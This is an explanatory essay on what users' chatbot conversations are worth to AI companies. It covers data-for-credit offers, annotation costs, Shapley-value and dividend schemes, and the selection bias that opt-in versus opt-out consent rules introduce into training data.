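The terms of four of the offers below come from the companies' own pages: OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program*, Google's price list, and the data policy of OpenRouter, a service that forwards developers' requests to models from many companies. The terms of xAI's *Free Credits Program* come from an unofficial copy. Neon is an app that buys recordings of phone calls.

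| Company | What it gives | What it gets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 1 million free tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones; a quarter of that in the two lowest usage tiers | API traffic | Running in September 2026 |
| xAI | $150 a month in credits | API requests | Apparently ended in May 2025 |
| Anthropic | 30% off until 31 July 2025 | Sessions in Claude Code, its programming tool | Sharing continues, with no discount listed |
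| OpenRouter | 1% off all model use | Prompts and answers | Running in December 2026 |
| Google | Free use of some Gemini models | Prompts and answers | Running in September 2026 |
| Neon | 15 to 30 cents a minute at launch | Phone calls, which it sells for AI training | Running in March 2026 |

A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so OpenAI's offer suits firms that run software on its models all day. OpenAI launched the offer in December 2024 and planned to end it two months later, but kept extending it. Organisations can stop sharing at any time, and OpenAI promises 30 days' notice before it ends the offer.

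xAI was more generous, but a team that joined could never opt out. A team that had spent $5 could get credits worth $1,800 a year. Teams in the UK and the European Economic Area were not eligible, perhaps because the GDPR requires consent to be as easy to withdraw as to give. The end date comes from *Grok (xAI) Free Tier Guide*, an unofficial list. It fits the company's current FAQ, SpaceXSI's *Security* (xAI now uses that name), which promises not to train on API traffic without explicit permission and lists no credits for giving it.

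In 2025, Anthropic offered a discount thirty times the size of OpenRouter's. The two companies had different uses for the data. Anthropic trains coding models, which can learn directly from programmers' sessions, while OpenRouter wants prompts to improve its own service and says it has never sold them. Anthropic still invites organisations to share sessions, and keeps them for up to two years even if the organisation leaves. It may get enough sessions without a discount, or it may no longer think extra sessions are worth paying for.

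The difference in price between Google's paid and free plans is a poor measure of what a developer's data is worth. A developer who sends the model Gemini 3.8 Flash a million tokens and gets 200,000 back pays $1.50 on the paid plan, where Google doesn't use the content to improve its products, and nothing on the free plan, where it does. Google will double the model's prices on 1 January 2027, but the developer's prompts won't become twice as useful. The free plan also attracts developers who may pay later, so Google would probably offer something like it even if the prompts were worthless.

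Neon pays users cash for recordings of their phone calls. When it launched in September 2025, it paid up to $30 a day, according to heise online's *For AI training*. An hour of talking earned $9 to $18, about what unskilled work pays in the United States. *Would You Share Your Phone Calls With a Company to Make Money?* (Aiello, 2026) reports that within eight days Neon was the second most popular free app in Apple's store. TechCrunch then found a security flaw that exposed users' recordings to other users, and Neon took the app offline for a time. By March 2026 it was advertising payment for calls with other Neon users, according to a copy of its store listing on FoxData, which at least means both people on the call have installed the app.

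Recordings of natural phone calls are scarce, as are other private records. In early 2026, xAI promised its employees $420 each for their tax returns, to make Grok better at tax questions before the April deadline. Two months later it still hadn't paid them, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Fails to Pay Staff $420 for Giving Their Tax Returns* (2026).

Companies mostly pay for data they can't collect by default, so a strict opt-in rule might raise the price of consumers' chats above zero.

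### What it would cost to hire someone

If users stopped sharing, a company could hire people to supply some of the same data. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI already hires hundreds of contractors to judge replies to real ChatGPT prompts. The contractors read each prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and criticise several replies. This work can replace a user's reaction, but the prompt still comes from the user.

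*The Economics of Alignment*, a post on a personal blog, estimates that a company pays $0.30 to $0.67 for one comparison between two answers. AfterQuery, which sells training data and so benefits if buyers expect high prices, cites several dollars for a high-quality comparison. The annotator gets only part of the price, which also covers recruitment, checking and the vendor's profit.

Companies also have to buy comparisons in bulk. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* prices a small contract, delivered over six weeks, at about $500,000. That would buy roughly 750,000 comparisons at 67 cents each, or 100,000 at $5. Buyers throw out more of the early batches than of later ones because of poor quality, and Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a finished model.

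Writing an answer takes longer than choosing one. An annotator who writes 30 words a minute needs almost seven minutes for a 200-word answer, which costs about $1.70 at $15 an hour and $5.60 at $50 an hour. The conversation about the letter to the landlord produced a comparison, a correction, a rating and a finished answer, so hiring someone to make the same set might cost a few dollars.

That is the most a sensible company would pay for the letter, and it could well pay less. *The Economics of Alignment* puts the cost of a language model's comparison at an eleventh of the human price, or about six cents. Lambert writes that many new teams already skip human data and use AI feedback. The company might also decide that it already has enough letters to landlords.

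In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated the replacement cost of all the training text for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, or what it would cost to pay people to write it from scratch. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Each word then costs about a fifth of a cent.

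Even so, the text would generally cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. For GPT-4 it would cost 300 times as much, and for DeepSeek-V3 about 6,000 times. The text would cost eight of ten companies more than a tenth of a year's revenue, and three of them more than all of it.

Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low figures. Their method prices the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, while its publisher spent $32 million on one edition, not counting printing. But their estimate is also too high in one way, because they assume that a developer who had to pay would commission every word, including repetitive marketing copy. Such a developer would surely buy less text and choose it more carefully. The estimate shows how much work people put into the data, but not that the data is worth that much to a company or that the company owes the people who wrote it the full cost.

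The same method gives a surprisingly large figure for chats. Someone who types 100 words a day types 36,500 words a year, which takes about 20 hours and would cost $78 at the wage Kandpal and Raffel use. Cox puts the number of ChatGPT users at more than 900 million. If they all typed that much, the total would be about $70 billion a year. OpenAI would never pay people to write that many requests for recipes and cover letters, and Meta already discards most of the chats it collects.

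### What one user adds

Marginal contribution comes closest to what people usually mean by the value of someone's data. The simplest way to measure it is to train the model with and without that person's data and compare the results. Researchers call the difference the leave-one-out value. But when two people have similar data, each person's data can seem worthless, because removing one set leaves the other.

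The economist and mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way round this in 1953. Imagine users joining the dataset one at a time, and note how much value each adds on arrival. The Shapley value is a user's average addition over every possible order. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ users and $v(S)$ is what a model trained on the group $S$ is worth, user $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

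The bracket is what user $i$ adds to the group $S$, and the fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the users in $S$ come before her.

In an invented example, two tenants, Ana and Beth, make nearly identical complaints about broken boilers, and a nurse, Carol, corrects medical answers. Either tenant's data alone is worth $60 to the company, but both tenants' data together is worth only $64. Carol's data adds $40 regardless of who else takes part, so the data from all three is worth $104.

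| Order of arrival | Ana adds | Beth adds | Carol adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Beth, Carol | $60 | $4 | $40 |
| Ana, Carol, Beth | $60 | $4 | $40 |
| Beth, Ana, Carol | $4 | $60 | $40 |
| Beth, Carol, Ana | $4 | $60 | $40 |
| Carol, Ana, Beth | $60 | $4 | $40 |
| Carol, Beth, Ana | $4 | $60 | $40 |
| **Average** | **$32** | **$32** | **$40** |

The Shapley values add up to $104, the whole value of the data. The leave-one-out values are $4, $4 and $40, which leaves $56 unassigned. Carol gets more than either tenant under both rules because nobody else supplies data like hers, even though her data alone is worth less than theirs.

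Each tenant's value shrinks quickly as the number of tenants grows. If a thousand tenants supplied identical complaints that were together worth $60, each tenant would have a Shapley value of six cents and a leave-one-out value of zero.

One person's conversations can also make other people's more valuable. A model may learn nothing from a handful of conversations in a rare dialect but become fluent with a few thousand. For most English-language requests, though, ChatGPT is long past the point where new conversations have this effect.

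Nobody can calculate exact Shapley values for a chatbot, because the formula requires a separate trained model for every possible group of users, and just thirty users form more than a billion groups. Researchers estimate the values by sampling some of the groups or by approximating the effect of retraining, but a single conversation's effect on a large model is so small that chance differences between training runs can easily hide it.

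### When similar people share

Ana has little bargaining power because of what the company can learn without her. If she alone refuses to share, the company loses $4, so it has no reason to pay her more than that. The same is true of Beth. If both refuse, the company loses $64. This is the economic case for bargaining as a group, and it is strongest for people whose data is interchangeable.

A user can also accept a lower price for her data when similar people share theirs. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues argue this in *Too Much Data* (2022), a theoretical paper about markets for personal data. When Beth shares her data, she reveals something about people like Ana. Ana then has less privacy left to protect, so she will accept less money for her own data. Ana's sharing lowers the price Beth will accept in the same way.

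A two-person version of their model shows how large the effect can be. A company is trying to estimate one fact about each woman and starts with one unit of uncertainty about each. If a woman shares, the company gets a reading of her own fact, blurred by noise as large as its original uncertainty. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two facts. If Beth has already shared, the extra information that Ana gives away about herself by sharing is

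$$\frac{(2-\rho^2)^2}{2(4-\rho^2)}.$$

This is 0.5 if the facts are unrelated and 0.22 if their correlation is 0.9. If each woman values her privacy at $10 per unit, the company must pay each of them $5 in the first case and $2.22 in the second.

Yet in the second case the company learns more about each woman, because it has both sets of data. Each loses privacy worth $6.27 and receives $2.22. Neither can avoid a loss by refusing, since Ana would still lose $4.05 worth of privacy through Beth's data and receive no money. Both willingly accept the deal, even though they would be better off if nobody shared.

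The low price people accept is therefore poor evidence that they don't value privacy. They may accept it only because they can't protect their privacy alone. A data union could be an alternative to a ban on sharing, because it could refuse deals that harm its members more than the payment benefits them.

The argument fits some chat data better than the rest. Thousands of other tenants' chats can help a company predict how someone like Ana votes or shops, but they don't reveal that her daughter has asthma, which only Ana or someone who knows her can disclose. Users therefore keep more control over the most private details in their conversations than the model implies.

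### Data dividends

In 2019, the governor of California proposed a "data dividend", under which people would share in the profits made from their data. In *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019) simulated how such payments might work. They estimated how much removing one contribution would change a model's error on each of ten standard classification tasks, such as spotting spam and predicting someone's income.

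They then had to turn those estimates into money. Some contributions made the model worse, and the researchers assumed that nobody would have to pay for having supplied bad data. They compared four ways to avoid negative payments:

- Shifting raises everyone's score until the lowest is zero.
- Clipping gives harmful contributions nothing.
- The absolute-value rule pays for large effects, whether good or bad, since a harmful example can help developers find a fault.
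- Binning pays people in the upper half twice as much as people in the lower half.

The choice of rule greatly affected how equal the payments were. Vincent and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets the same amount and 100 when one person gets everything. On tasks with one contribution per person, shifting produced nearly equal payments. Clipping and the absolute-value rule sometimes gave an index of about 80, roughly twice that of American incomes. In the income task, a few people got 25 to 50 times the average payment.

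Some rules also paid demographic groups very differently. In the same task, the absolute-value rule paid the median man 2.5 times as much as the median woman. Under clipping, the lower-paid group's median payment averaged 24% of the higher-paid group's across the comparisons. Shifting produced no meaningful gap, but mainly because it pays everyone about the same. One very harmful contribution can set the zero point so low that the differences between other contributors barely affect their payments.

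These were small models from before the chatbot era, and the method worked worst on the most complex of them. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the true effects for the simplest kind of model, and 0.24 for neural networks, the family that includes chatbots. A company that used it to pay chatbot users would pay them very unequal sums based partly on noise. An equal payment to everyone who shares would be cruder but easier to defend, and no one would have to value individual chats.

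### A yearly payment

An equal payment is also easy to calculate. If a company has yearly revenue $R$ and shares a fraction $s$ of it among $N$ users, each gets

$$p = \frac{sR}{N}.$$

Suppose a company with 900 million users has annual revenue of $20 billion, a round figure chosen for the example, and divides a tenth of it equally among them. Each user would get $2.22 a year. The table shows the payment under other assumptions.

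| Revenue | Share paid out | Users paid | Each user gets per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 10% | 900 million | $2.22 |
| $20 billion | 1% | 900 million | $0.22 |
| $20 billion | 50% | 900 million | $11.11 |
| $60 billion | 10% | 900 million | $6.67 |
| $20 billion | 10% | 90 million | $22.22 |
| $60 billion | 50% | 90 million | $333.33 |

The payment reaches hundreds of dollars only if revenue triples, half of it goes to users, and nine in ten users get nothing. A company could hardly give away half its revenue and still pay for computing and staff. If users received a share of profit instead, they would get nothing in any year the company made a loss.

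The right share is also hard to determine. It should reflect how much revenue the company would lose without its users' conversations, and no company has published such an estimate. A tenth could easily be too high, because much of a chatbot's revenue depends on web text, computing and engineers. It could also be too low if conversations keep the product ahead of its rivals.

### What users would accept

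Two dollars is probably less than most people would ask for. Prince and Wallsten surveyed people in six countries in 2019 and estimated that they would want an average of about $6 a month, or $72 a year, to let a company read their text messages. Text messages resemble AI chats more closely than most other data people have put a price on.

What people do can differ a lot from what they say in such surveys. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) found that shoppers valued the same privacy more when they already had it. They gave each shopper either a $10 gift card that left no record of what its owner bought or a $12 card that let the researchers track purchases, then offered to swap it for the other. Of the shoppers who started with the private card, 52% kept it, but only 10% of those who started with the tracked card gave up $2 to switch.

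It is difficult to use any single figure as the price users would accept, because the figure should depend on which question they are asked. Chatbot users start with training switched on, so asking what they would pay to switch it off should give a low number. Asking what they would want in return for switching it on should give a higher one. The second question fits better if conversations belong to users until they agree to share them, but whether they do is disputed.

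Neon's early success shows that some people will sell conversations for a few dollars, but not what people who never downloaded the app would want. A company that needs only some of its users' chats could recruit those who would accept the least money, though that would change whose chats end up in the data.

### The cost of paying

Small payments can cost almost as much to send as they are worth. Suppose sending money costs 30 cents per person and checking that each person is real costs $1 a year (both figures are invented). A payment of $2.22 would shrink to 92 cents, and administration would take well over half of the $2 billion set aside for users.

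Without the check, someone with 10,000 fake accounts could collect about $22,000 a year. Paying per prompt would invite more fraud, because a language model can write the prompts. At Google's current price for Gemini 3.8 Flash, generating a fake 200-token prompt costs less than a tenth of a cent, so a company that paid one cent per prompt would soon be buying mostly machine-written text.

Paying by Shapley value wouldn't stop this either. Suppose Ana's and Beth's data were identical and worth $60 in total, and each received $30. If Ana opened a second account and pasted in the same complaint, each of the three accounts would get $20, and Ana would collect $40 without contributing anything new.

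Payment can also conflict with privacy. To pay for individual contributions, a company must record who wrote what, which is the information de-identification is supposed to remove. Paying every user the same amount requires less information, since the company only has to know who has training switched on.

Credits avoid some of these costs, which may be one reason OpenAI and xAI chose them. Nobody has to send money, and fake accounts are less attractive when the reward is more use of the product. OpenAI also requires a positive account balance, and xAI's $5 minimum would have deterred people from opening thousands of accounts. A chatbot company could similarly give its subscribers a discount. On a subscription of $20 a month, $2.22 a year is a discount of about 1%, roughly what OpenRouter gives.

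## Who ends up in the data under each rule

Asking for permission changes whose conversations a company gets, as well as how many. If people who agree to training want different things from a chatbot than people who refuse, a model trained only on the first group's conversations will suit that group better. Statisticians call this selection bias, an error caused by differences between the people in a dataset and the people it should represent.

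Two of the companies' arguments depend on how large this error is. Microsoft says that training by default helps Copilot serve more languages and regions. In Europe, a company that relies on legitimate interest can argue that asking for consent first would leave it with a narrower group of users. Both arguments assume that an opt-in rule changes which kinds of users are in the data, not only how many.

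### The size of the error

Suppose a share $r$ of users refuse or, under an opt-in rule, never answer. Let $\bar{y}_A$ be the average of some quantity among users who agree, and $\bar{y}_R$ the average among the rest. The average over all users is

$$\bar{y} = (1-r)\,\bar{y}_A + r\,\bar{y}_R.$$

A company that sees only the users who agree will report $\bar{y}_A$, so its error is

$$\bar{y}_A - \bar{y} = r\,(\bar{y}_A - \bar{y}_R).$$

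In words, the error equals the share who refuse times the difference between those who agree and those who refuse.

In an invented example, a company wants to know how many users prefer the shorter of two drafts. The true figure is 56%.

| | Opt-in | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Users who share their chats | 20% | 95% |
| Sharers who prefer the shorter draft | 40% | 55% |
| Other users who prefer the shorter draft | 60% | 75% |
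| Error in the company's estimate | 80% × −20 = −16 points | 5% × −20 = −1 point |

Sharers and non-sharers differ by 20 points under both rules, but the opt-in error is 16 times as large because 16 times as many users are missing. That error is large enough to reverse the result, so a reward model trained on the opt-in data would learn to favour the longer draft even though most users want the shorter one.

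If users who share their conversations had the same tastes as those who don't, the error would be zero even if only one user in a hundred agreed. When their tastes differ, a high rate of agreement limits the error. If 5% of users are missing, no percentage can be off by more than five points, however unusual those users are.

Collecting more data doesn't reduce the bias, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of users. It only reduces the error due to chance, which for a random sample of $n$ people is typically about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true share. In this example, with a million volunteers, the error due to chance is only about 0.05 points, but the estimate is still 16 points too low. Ten users picked at random, if all of them answered, would typically miss by about the same amount.

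Researchers can rarely check the formula against real data because they can't see the people who refused. *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where they could. Of 2,202 men having a first prostate biopsy at an American veterans' hospital, 44% did not give written consent to a separate study that involved giving blood. The hospital's review board had waived consent for reading the records, so the researchers knew everyone's biopsy results. The biopsy found cancer in 58% of the men who consented and 69% of the rest. The rate for all the men was 63%, so a study of only those who consented would have been five points too low. That error is the 11-point difference between the groups multiplied by the 44% who did not consent. Giving blood is a bigger request than sharing a chat, so the size of this error is a poor guide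 to chatbots.

### Patients asked about their records

No chatbot company appears to have published a comparison of opt-in and opt-out rules. Medical researchers, who often want to reuse patients' records, have tried both. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, a systematic review by de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), found 15 studies that reported how many people agreed. In the 13 that used only an opt-in rule, 84% of 72,418 people agreed, but the rate in individual studies ranged from 19% to 99%. In the one study that used only an opt-out rule, 97% stayed in.

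The remaining study is the most informative because it assigned people to the two rules at random. Researchers in South Australia wrote to 1,129 families about linking their children's vaccination and hospital records. Under the opt-in rule, 21% took part, compared with 96% under the opt-out rule. Parents with a university education were more than three times as likely to opt in as those who had left school by about 16, and parents in the highest income bracket were twice as likely as those in the lowest. Under the opt-out rule, the researchers found no differences in education or income, although men were slightly less likely to take part. Only 25 families opted out, which is too few to show much about who they were, but leaving out so few could hardly have distorted the results.

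*Ethical issues in implementation research* describes another randomised trial, which invited people to a clinic for a study of angina, a kind of chest pain caused by heart disease. Under the opt-in rule 38% came, compared with 50% under the opt-out rule. The paper reports that the opt-out group was in poorer health, so the opt-in rule missed some of the sicker patients.

de Man and colleagues conclude that people who opt in are more likely to be male, educated, well off and healthy. The evidence for education is consistent, but it comes from only two studies. The claim about men rests on one study of four, since the other three found no difference. Poorer health among people who didn't consent appeared in two of the four studies that looked for it. One of these was a breast cancer registry in New Zealand, where the cancer had spread in 13% of the women who did not consent and 3% of those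 who did. A registry of the consenters alone would make survival look better than it is. Some of the missing women may never have received a form, so a failure to ask can bias the data as much as a refusal.

An earlier review, *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (Kho, Duffett and colleagues, 2009), found even less of a pattern. It covered 17 studies in which researchers asked for active consent, and 67% of 161,604 eligible patients gave it. Those who agreed nearly always differed from the others in some way, but the direction varied. Women were more likely than men to agree in two studies and less likely in four. All six studies that measured health found differences, and in two of them the patients who took part were sicker. *REPRESENT*, a study of more than 40,000 patients at a Swiss hospital, also found that those who consented had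 more illnesses. They were older and better off too, but less likely to have dementia or a drug problem. An opt-in rule is therefore likely to distort the data, but nobody can safely predict in which direction.

Consent rates depended heavily on how researchers asked. In the opt-in studies that de Man and colleagues reviewed, 57% of people agreed when asked by post, 86% when asked aloud, mostly by telephone, and 90% when the question was part of registration or intake. People also agreed more often to research in general (90%) than to a single study (79%). A chatbot company can show every user the question on screen and wait for an answer, so the 21% who replied to a letter in Australia is a poor forecast of the rate it would get.

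*From opt-out to opt-in consent for secondary use of medical data* reports that fewer than 1% of patients at a Dutch hospital withdrew under its old opt-out rule, but nearly 11% refused once staff asked them directly. If only 11% of a chatbot company's users refused, the company would have little reason to complain about selection bias, but more would probably refuse. Patients have reasons to help a hospital that they may not have to help OpenAI, and somewhere between a quarter and half of people said yes to Apple's tracking prompt, which also required an answer.

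### WildChat and its expert users

Researchers outside the chatbot companies can't usually see users' conversations, so many rely on WildChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations. To collect it, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, put two free chatbots running OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Visitors needed no account, but they had to agree to share their conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) reports that they had to agree twice, and that the second pop-up read "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." The first release holds more than a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024.

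This opt-in rule compensates users with free use of a chatbot, which is worth most to heavy users. Hugging Face's visitors also tend to know a lot about AI. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the offer also drew people who couldn't afford a subscription, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to test a model's limits with explicit requests.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) measured how unusual WildChat's users are by comparing them with 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They sampled Copilot users at random from each level of activity, from one day of use to 50 or more. A language model sorted every conversation by subject and by what the user was trying to do. In the table, occasional users were active on 1 to 10 days and heavy users on 26 or more.

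| Share of conversations about | Occasional Copilot users | Heavy Copilot users | Occasional WildChat users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Even WildChat's occasional users asked about programming more often than Copilot's heavy users did. Hicke and Tomlinson also measured how much the mix of subjects differed between groups, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the mixes are identical. It was 0.28 between WildChat and Copilot's occasional users, and 0.19 between WildChat and Copilot's heavy users.

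Heavy Copilot users also wrote more complex messages and seemed to complete more of their tasks, which is why Hicke and Tomlinson describe WildChat's users as unusually proficient. The evidence on completed tasks is weak, and less convincing than the difference in topics, because two people who checked a sample of the conversations agreed only 62% of the time.

People's habits barely changed over the six months, and those who became heavy users had behaved differently from other users since their first conversations. A developer therefore can't assume that beginners will soon want what experts want. If the data leaves out occasional users, the model will continue to lack what they need.

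### Telling seven datasets apart

WildChat is one of several public collections, and each recruited people in its own way. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, tested how different the results are by asking whether a computer could tell which collection a conversation came from. They used seven datasets:

- two releases of WildChat
- two sets from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare AI models, one of which also includes chats from a demonstration of a model called Vicuna
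- ShareGPT and ShareChat, which contain conversations that users chose to share
- HH-RLHF, for which Anthropic paid crowdworkers to talk to a model

Suh and Chang took 50,000 English conversations from each dataset and deleted obvious clues, such as the placeholders some datasets use for names. They also left out the chatbot's answers. A language model converted the users' words into numbers, and a simple classifier learned to predict which dataset each conversation came from. On conversations it hadn't seen, it was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. The paid crowdworkers were the easiest to recognise, at 86%.

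Differences in topic explain only a small part of this result. The researchers compared three of the datasets in pairs, using subsets with the same mix of topics, purposes, kinds of follow-up and lengths. Accuracy fell by only three to six points, to between 75% and 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. People in different datasets therefore write differently even when they ask for similar things. A developer who balances a dataset by topic will miss most of this difference.

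Who ends up in the data can also affect how developers judge their models. Some developers test chatbots on simulated users, which are language models trained to imitate people. Suh and Chang trained a simulated user on each of seven datasets and had each one bring the same school maths problems to the same chatbot. The chatbot solved between 10% and 27% of them, depending on the simulated user's training data. It did no better than a smaller chatbot when the simulated user was trained on WildChat, but solved 25% of the problems to the smaller one's 14% when the simulated user was trained on ShareGPT.

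Neither of these studies shows how a consent rule affects the data, because recruitment, product and consent rule all vary together. Copilot was part of a search engine, and at the start of the period 62% of its conversations were simple factual lookups. That alone would make its users look less expert than WildChat's under any consent rule. The classifier could tell even the two WildChat releases apart 63% of the time, although both recruited people in the same way. To isolate the effect of the consent rule, a company would have to randomly assign users of one chatbot to different rules, as the Australian researchers did with families.

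Two studies give slightly more direct evidence because they compare people who use the same product. One of them, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, and asked them to donate their chat logs. The 237 who donated were more likely than the others to be single, to have used the service for a long time and to confide in it. People who used it more intensively or reported higher well-being were less likely to donate. Data from volunteers would therefore overstate how often users of this service are unhappy.

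*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found almost no selection of this kind among people who had already donated ChatGPT logs and were asked for more. The 425 who agreed had a median of 0.25 conversations a day, and the 342 others had 0.26. But because everyone in this comparison had donated before, it leaves out people who never share their logs.

Sharing can also affect which of a person's conversations end up in the data. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had made public through a link. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of the users' messages as toxic, compared with about 6% in WildChat, probably because people don't post links to their worst conversations. Yan and colleagues argue that their data is more natural because WildChat's users knew that researchers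 would see what they typed. Each conversation may have been more natural as it happened, but a person who shares one chat in a hundred has selected far more strictly than WildChat's users did.

### Who is missing when everyone is in by default

An opt-out rule keeps more people in the data, but they still aren't a fair sample of users, partly because people who type more make up more of the data. In about a third of WildChat's English conversations, users ask for fiction, including role-play and erotica. Gupta and colleagues found that 2% of the people who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of those conversations. One of them requested versions of the same time-travel story in more than 30 conversations. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34% to 7%.

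WildChat is an extreme case, but heavy users account for a disproportionate share of the conversations in any log to some degree. They should count for more if the company wants a model that does well in the average conversation, but not if it wants one that suits the average user.

Default training also leaves out most business accounts. A hospital's nurses or a law firm's staff may use a chatbot all day without adding anything to the data. No public study appears to have measured how much this matters. Many people do office work on personal accounts, which narrows the gap, and AI companies can hire professionals to supply some of what is still missing. Sensitive conversations are probably scarce too, because a user who allows training can still switch to a temporary chat before asking about a rash or a debt.

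The largest missing group is people who don't use chatbots. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT in June 2025. That figure has probably fallen since, but it limits how much the consent rule can do. Most adults are missing under either rule. If 34% of adults have used ChatGPT and 95% of those users stay in the data, the company hears from about 32% of adults. If 20% of users opt in, it hears from about 7%.

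Zhou and colleagues surveyed 94 regular users and 136 people who rarely or never used chatbots. The non-users were more likely to be women, to live in rural areas and to have less education. They were also more than four times as likely to name physical tasks among their most important tasks, and 60% more likely to name caring for others. In interviews, some non-users said they wanted to learn but had nobody to show them. Others described problems a chatbot might help with, such as finding a time when a mixed group of pupils could meet.

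Zhou and colleagues report that only 5% of the American online crowdworkers they surveyed had never used a chatbot. This suggests that a company that replaces its users with annotators hired online, to make up for its users' biases, will mostly hire other chatbot users. The survey was small and recruited people online, so it probably missed those least comfortable with computers.

### Quotas, weights and paid samples

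Researchers can recruit the people they need instead of taking whoever turns up. For PRISM, a dataset published in 2024, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues paid 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. They recorded each person's background alongside the ratings, and for Britain and the United States they set quotas for each demographic group to match the census. PRISM therefore shows whose preferences a model is learning, which WildChat can't do because it records little about its users beyond a rough location.

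Paid participants may not discuss the same things they would at home. In some of PRISM's conversations, the researchers asked people to bring up their values or a controversial subject. Two newer projects avoid this by collecting conversations that people had already had. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people requested their data from OpenAI under the GDPR and donated their chat histories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for 202,590 conversations. Participants handed over everything in their accounts, so they couldn't choose only their best chats, although they could have deleted some beforehand. Both projects still include only people willing to hand over years of private conversations for money. *How People Use ChatGPT* set no quotas, and 66% of its participants were men.

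Quotas make a sample match the population only on the characteristics that researchers think to include. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) recruited 1,510 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and aimed to match the adult population by gender, race and age. The sample came close on gender and race, but 59% of participants had a four-year degree, compared with 34% of American adults.

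Researchers can correct some of this afterwards by counting people from under-represented groups more heavily, which is called weighting. In that sample, each graduate would count as 0.57 of a person and everyone else as 1.61. Suppose half of the graduates and 70% of the others prefer a shorter answer (invented figures). The raw result would be 58%, and the weighted result would be 63%, the same as in a sample with the right proportion of graduates. Weighting makes the result slightly less precise because it depends more heavily on fewer people. The 1,510 participants would be about as informative as 1,200 in a sample that needed no weights.

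Weighting removes the differences between groups but not the differences within them. If group $g$ makes up a share $W_g$ of the population and a share $r_g$ of its members refuse, the error that remains is

$$\sum_g W_g\, r_g\,(\bar{y}_{A,g} - \bar{y}_{R,g}).$$

This is the earlier formula applied to each group separately. Graduates who share their chats may care less about privacy than graduates who refuse, and reweighting the sharers' chats won't show what the others would have typed. Reweighting also can't represent a group that has nobody in the data.

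A chatbot company would also have to know which group each user belongs to. Most users have never told it their education or income, and asking them would mean collecting more personal data to use the conversations more fairly. It could instead ask only a few thousand paid volunteers.

Other corrections don't require personal details. A company can limit how many conversations it takes from each user, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, or from each AI character, as Meta does.

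Suh and Chang tested a method that could combine a small, carefully recruited sample with a large, skewed log. They trained a classifier to estimate the probability $s$ that a conversation came from the dataset they wanted to imitate, then drew conversations from the other six datasets with probability proportional to

$$\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

Conversations that looked typical of the target were therefore more likely to be selected. Simulated users trained on the selected conversations predicted the target's messages better than those trained on the same number of random conversations. For three of the seven datasets, 20,000 selected conversations worked better than 40,000 random ones.

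The researchers tested this only on simulated users, and their targets were existing datasets, none of which is representative of any population. But a company that had to ask permission could try the same method. It could pay a few thousand people, chosen to match its users, for their full histories, and use those to select from the conversations of everyone who had opted in. That would reduce the problem of having a narrow group of volunteers, as long as at least one of them had typed the kind of thing that the missing users type. The company would still have to ask people who have never used a chatbot what they need.

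## How well users' reactions serve as alignment data

A chatbot user reacts to get something she wants, such as a shorter letter or a working program, whereas an annotator follows instructions about what makes an answer good. Training on users' reactions teaches a model what satisfies people at that moment, which isn't always what is accurate or good for them. When companies argue for collecting conversations by default, they assume that satisfying answers are accurate and good for users often enough for the data to improve the models.

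### Few people press the buttons

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 Google programmers who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The programmers sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 answers, or 0.6%. Ratings are even rarer on Meta's chatbot, where users put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

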